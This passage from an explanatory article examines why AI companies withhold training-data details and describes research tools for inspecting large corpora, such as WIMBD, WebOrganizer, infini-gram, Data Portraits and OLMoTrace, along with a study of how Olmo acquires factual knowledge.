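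The paper was detailed enough to show that a slogan was misleading, which few of the EU summaries could do. The announcement came only weeks after news of Lo's move to Microsoft, so he probably had little to do with it.

### Why companies withhold data

Lawsuits are the most obvious reason AI companies disclose less about their data. Meta listed Books3 among its sources for Llama 1, and its lawyers may have noticed the risk of publishing such a list, although the Dolma paper doesn't explain why Meta stopped naming its sources.

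Anthropic's settlement with authors shows how much the provenance of training data can cost a company. As Willison recounts, a court found that training on books was fair use, but Anthropic had also downloaded pirated copies from Books3 and similar collections. In September 2025, it agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per book. Anthropic said it hadn't used those copies to train its commercial models. The legal trouble came from how the company got the books, which a good provenance record would show. Orr argues that such suits have given companies an incentive to be opaque, but they also give authors a good reason to want disclosure.

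But fear of lawsuits can't explain all of the secrecy. Willison also describes an investigation by the news site 404 Media, in which a bookseller hid a tracking device in a book that was part of a large anonymous order. The book ended up at an Amazon facility in Las Vegas, where workers cut up books and scan them. Willison reads the Anthropic ruling to mean that buying a book, scanning it and training on the result appears to be legal in the United States. The buyer still hid its identity from the bookseller, perhaps because it was worried about prices, its reputation or its rivals.

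One serious concern is that rivals will use what a company discloses, as Lo's team did when it used other companies' papers to build a competing model. In the Interconnects interview, Soldaini says he isn't surprised that big labs label their training documents by category, but adds, "I want to know how they use them," which a competitor would also want to know. xAI has challenged AB 2013 in court, arguing that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and violates its right to free speech. A federal court in California denied the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing.

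The trade-secret argument is strongest for filtering methods and the exact mixture of sources, which take many experiments to work out. It is much weaker for the name of a crawler, because competitors gain almost nothing from knowing it and website owners need it to block the crawler.

Contracts are another obstacle, including for Ai2. Soldaini says in the interview that people offer to sell the team data "all the time", but when the team asks, "are you cool if we release the data?", "Of course they're not." So a fully open developer has to turn down data that its competitors can buy. A contract that forbids publishing the text can still let a company describe it, though some sellers may also insist on confidentiality.

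Openness also takes a lot of work. Lo, if the transcript has the right speaker, calls it "such a time sink." He explains that good data is hard to get and that the team has to do its due diligence on anything it wants to share, so it may put a lot of effort into studying a source before it knows whether it can release it. He and Soldaini concede that a lab with secret data can move faster, which makes it unlikely that many companies will follow Ai2's example voluntarily. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the most opaque topics, and they suggest considering regulation.

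These are mostly reasons not to release a corpus, and they are less convincing as reasons not to describe one. Llama 1's list of sources and percentages would fit on half a page, and any company that has trained a model already has these numbers for its own data, so lack of time doesn't excuse leaving them out. The risk of a lawsuit might excuse it from the company's point of view, but the public has little reason to accept that excuse.

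### Lo and policymakers

In January 2026, Lo posted about talking with Patty Murray, a Democratic senator from Washington State. There is no known public account of what he told her or whether they discussed training data.

Murray also hosted a discussion of AI in Seattle, probably a separate event, which her office described in an undated press release, *In Seattle, Murray Highlights Urgent Need to Deploy AI Safely, Transparently*. The release names seven participants, including Noah Smith, a co-author of the Dolma paper, but not Lo. It is mostly about workers and doesn't mention training data.

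Lo has taken no known public position on AB 2013 or the EU's rules. In the abstract for his February 2026 talk, he promotes Olmo 3 as offering "full transparency across every development stage," but that describes his own team's model. The Dolma paper argues that researchers and users need to know more about training data, but it doesn't call for a law, and a reader could accept its argument and still see no value in mandatory summaries.

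## Tools for searching and inspecting large corpora

Publishing a corpus lets outsiders check what is in it, but nobody can read all of one as large as Dolma. It contains about 2.3 trillion words, which would take more than 17,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. Soldaini and colleagues list as a limitation that the corpus is "impossible to fully inspect." They write that search and counting tools help inspect parts of it but can't assess every document.

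A datasheet mostly records how the makers built a corpus, and they may not know what ended up in it. Lo co-wrote one tool for finding out, WebOrganizer, which sorts web pages by topic and format. Most of the other tools are by his colleagues at Ai2 or by outside researchers.

### Counting what is in a corpus

In *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues complain that makers of large corpora usually describe how they built a corpus but not what it contains. Their set of tools, WIMBD, can search a corpus and count what is in it. Soldaini and Groeneveld are among the paper's thirteen authors, but Lo is not.

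WIMBD counts things by splitting the corpus among many processors and adding up their results. This is easy for document lengths, but finding duplicates would require keeping every document already seen in memory, which would take over 800 gigabytes for C4. WIMBD therefore stores a short code computed from each document's text and treats documents with the same code as identical. For searching, it uses Elasticsearch, a standard search engine that keeps a list of the documents containing each word, like the index at the back of a book.

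The team ran sixteen analyses on ten corpora, including S2ORC and peS2o, collections of academic papers that Lo helped make. About half the documents in RedPajama were duplicates, as were over 60 percent of those in the Pile, though the Pile's makers had repeated some sources on purpose. OSCAR, a web corpus, contained 1.8 million copies of a notice telling visitors to register before logging in.

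The team searched for personal information using patterns that match email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and checked samples of 100 matches by hand. mC4-en, the English part of a multilingual web corpus, had the most, with an estimated 201 million email addresses and 4 billion phone numbers. But only 66 percent of the sampled phone number matches were real phone numbers. In peS2o the figure was 31 percent, perhaps because academic papers contain many other long numbers.

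The team also searched four of the corpora for questions from 82 tests. For 15 of the tests, at least 5 percent of the questions appeared in at least one corpus. RedPajama was the most contaminated, with over half the questions from eight of the tests and every question from COPA, a test of reasoning about cause and effect. These figures are upper bounds for exact copies, since the search only required all the parts of a question to appear somewhere in the same document. It would also have missed reworded questions.

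Elazar ran WIMBD on Dolma too, and the Dolma paper includes the results. Most of the web documents date from 2020 to 2022. Google's patent search contributed the most tokens of any website, followed by the sites of the scientific publishers Nature and Frontiers. This would be hard to guess from a list of downloads and filters. Besides the six test sets that appear in Dolma in full, the search found over 90 percent of HumanEval, a widely used programming test.

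WIMBD also improved Dolma before its release. Elazar and colleagues report that their analysis exposed bugs in an early version of the deduplication. Anyone writing a datasheet at that point would have unknowingly described a step that wasn't working properly.

Soldaini and colleagues say that WIMBD helps people inspect subsets of a corpus. It can also run a count over every document, but someone has to decide what to count, and a problem that nobody has thought of won't show up in the totals.

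### Labeling web pages

Another approach is to label every page by what kind of text it is. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) did this with WebOrganizer in *Organize the Web*. Lo is the second of six authors, after Alexander Wettig of Princeton.

WebOrganizer gives each page one of 24 topics, such as health or history, and one of 24 formats, such as tutorial or academic writing. The researchers drafted the categories, had a large language model classify sample pages, read the results and revised the categories. When the model couldn't reliably tell comment sections from discussion forums, for example, they merged the two. Running the large model on a whole corpus would have cost too much, so they trained a much smaller one to imitate it and used that to label 200 billion tokens.

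They wanted the labels to match "meaningful human categories." They also tried grouping similar pages automatically, but the groups had no names and mostly reflected topic rather than format.

In the Interconnects interview, a line attributed to Lo gives a practical reason for preferring labels that people can understand: "you want tags that are actionable." If adding more of some kind of text keeps improving a model, the team will eventually run out of it. To negotiate a deal for more or generate it, they need to know what kind of text it is, and a label like "cluster 17" doesn't tell them.

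This is a model builder's argument, but such labels also help with documentation, one of the purposes Wettig and colleagues list. Readers learn much more from a breakdown by topic and format than from "Common Crawl, 2.5 trillion tokens."

The labels also helped the researchers examine what a "quality" filter does. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on different selections from the corpus and compared their average scores on nine tests. The baseline, trained on text that they had only deduplicated and cleaned with simple rules, scored 51.6 percent. Changing the proportions of topics and formats raised the score to 54.6 percent, slightly above the 54.2 percent from FineWeb-Edu, a filter that favors educational pages. Combining the new proportions with the filter gave 56.2 percent.

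They then copied the mix of topics and formats that FineWeb-Edu selects, without using the filter to choose individual pages. This gave up to 84 percent of the filter's benefit. Much of what FineWeb-Edu scores as quality therefore seems to be a preference for certain subjects and kinds of writing, which supports the Dolma team's objection to the term "quality". The result doesn't hold for every filter, since copying the mix from a second one worked considerably less well.

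WebOrganizer's categories are broad. Mathematics falls under science and technology, for instance, so the labels can't be used to measure how much mathematics a corpus contains. According to Heineman's slides, WebOrganizer still became a step in preparing the web text for Olmo 3. Heineman also advises people to inspect their data often, mainly to catch obvious problems such as spam. Once the text is legible, he recommends using experiments instead of intuition to judge whether it could be better.

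### Looking up a passage

Counts and labels describe a corpus as a whole, but checking whether it contains a particular sentence requires an index, because scanning trillions of tokens for every question would take too long. In *Infini-gram*, which Lo did not co-author, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built such an index using a suffix array.

A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of a text. The string "aabaca" has six of them, which look like this in alphabetical order:

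| Row | Starts at character | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | a |
| 2 | 1 | aabaca |
| 3 | 2 | abaca |
| 4 | 4 | aca |
| 5 | 3 | baca |
| 6 | 5 | ca |

The suffix array is the middle column: 6, 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. The computer doesn't have to store the suffixes themselves, because it can look them up in the original text.

All the suffixes that begin with the same letters are next to each other, so the program can count how often "a" occurs by finding the first and last rows that begin with "a." These are rows 1 and 4, so "a" occurs four times. The middle column gives the position of each occurrence.

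The program finds a row much as a person looks up a word in a paper dictionary. To find "ac," it might try row 3, which is too early in the alphabet, then row 5, which is too late, and then row 4, which matches. Each step rules out about half of the remaining rows, so searching a corpus of a trillion tokens takes about 40 steps.

Infini-gram does this with tokens in place of letters. It needs seven bytes per token, or about 21 terabytes for Dolma, but it can usually count a phrase in under 20 milliseconds. Liu and colleagues also put up a website where anyone could search Dolma and three other corpora. Writers can use it to check whether their work is in Dolma and, if it is, ask Ai2 to remove it. But it also helps strangers look for phone numbers that the filters missed.

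An index like this contains the whole text, so a company can't publish one and keep its data secret. Marone and Van Durme (2023), of Johns Hopkins University, avoid this problem in *Data Portraits* by loading 50-character pieces of the corpus into a Bloom filter, the structure that Dolma's toolkit uses to find duplicates. Users can test whether a passage matches, but they can't see the document it came from.

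The pieces don't overlap, which saves space, but only a passage of at least 99 characters is guaranteed to contain a whole one. The filter for the Pile takes up 27 gigabytes, about 3 percent of the corpus's size. It gives a false match for about one piece in a thousand, so a run of matches is much better evidence than a single one.

*StarCoder* (2023), a paper about a code-writing model, describes a filter of this kind that programmers can use to check whether the model has copied its training data. The data came from a public collection, so the filter wasn't tested on secret data. If a company released a filter for a secret corpus, outsiders would have to trust that the company had loaded the whole corpus into it.

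### Tracing a model's output

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, used infini-gram to match a model's answers to its training text. Soldaini and Groeneveld are among the authors, but Lo isn't. For the largest Olmo 2 model, the system searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of training data, including the data for post-training. It works in five steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, without running past the end of a sentence or splitting a word.
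2. Keep the stretches made up of the most unusual combinations of tokens, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer.
3. Fetch up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and combine results from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how closely their words match the question and answer.

The suffix array speeds up the first step by sparing the program from trying every possible stretch. Suppose it searches "aabaca" for "abc," which isn't there. In the table, "abc" would fall between "abaca" and "aca," and the longest match has to be with one of these neighbors. Here it is "ab," from "abaca." The program therefore needs only one search to find the longest match for each starting point. In a test on 98 conversations, the system took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer.

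If Olmo outputs the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user can click on the phrase, see documents that contain it and judge how reliable they are. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating these documents as the cause of the answer or as evidence that it is true.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, gives an example in which OLMoTrace matches several phrases in a short biography of Celine Dion to text in the training data, including one about her winning the 1988 Eurovision Song Contest. The survey says this process enables "attribution of memorised content," but this claim is too strong. Many web pages probably mention her win in similar words, and the model might have written the same sentence without any particular one of them. It could also have learned the fact from pages that worded it differently.

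Many of the matches are off topic. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate the results, and it rated 63.3 percent of the top-ranked documents and 55.1 percent of the top five as relevant.

Exact matching can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and other identifiers. Each new name broke a match into shorter pieces, which appeared in many other documents. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 percentage points below another method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source. It did better on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. The experiments were preliminary, but any tool that relies on exact matches will have this weakness.

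### Changing the data and training again

To find out whether a piece of text affects a model, researchers have to change the training data and see what happens. Hoyeon Chang, Minjoon Seo (a professor at KAIST in South Korea) and their colleagues did this with Olmo in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024).

The team took checkpoints from early, middle and late in Olmo's training and resumed training from each. About every 100 steps, they added new facts to a batch of training text and left the rest of the batch unchanged. They then tested the model on those facts and tracked how much probability it gave to the right words.

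The probability jumped each time a fact appeared in training, then fell as training continued on other text, but the gains built up with repeated exposure. The 7-billion-parameter model behaved this way at all three stages, while an early checkpoint of the 1-billion-parameter model was much less stable. Ai2's *Studying how models learn* (2025) reports that exact repeats made the model memorize a fact quickly but forget it faster, and that paraphrases slowed the forgetting. This limits OLMoTrace, which can't find paraphrases.

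The team chose Olmo because Ai2 had published its checkpoints, the order of its training data and the other information needed to resume training. Seo told Ai2 that no other "sufficiently good" model was open in this way. That may be a little generous, since Amber's makers had also released their data, though Seo may not have thought Amber good enough.

Near the end of the Interconnects interview, Lo, if the transcript's speaker labels are correct, says he would like to see more projects that require fully open releases. His example is replaying the training between two checkpoints with different data and seeing how far the new model departs from the original. He wonders whether the two would eventually "reconverge," and whether the same change would matter more early or late in training.

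The KAIST team had already tried a version of this. The forgetting they observed suggests that the effect of a small change partly fades. But they only added some facts to otherwise unchanged text. Removing all the Reddit posts between two checkpoints, for example, might have a much more lasting effect.
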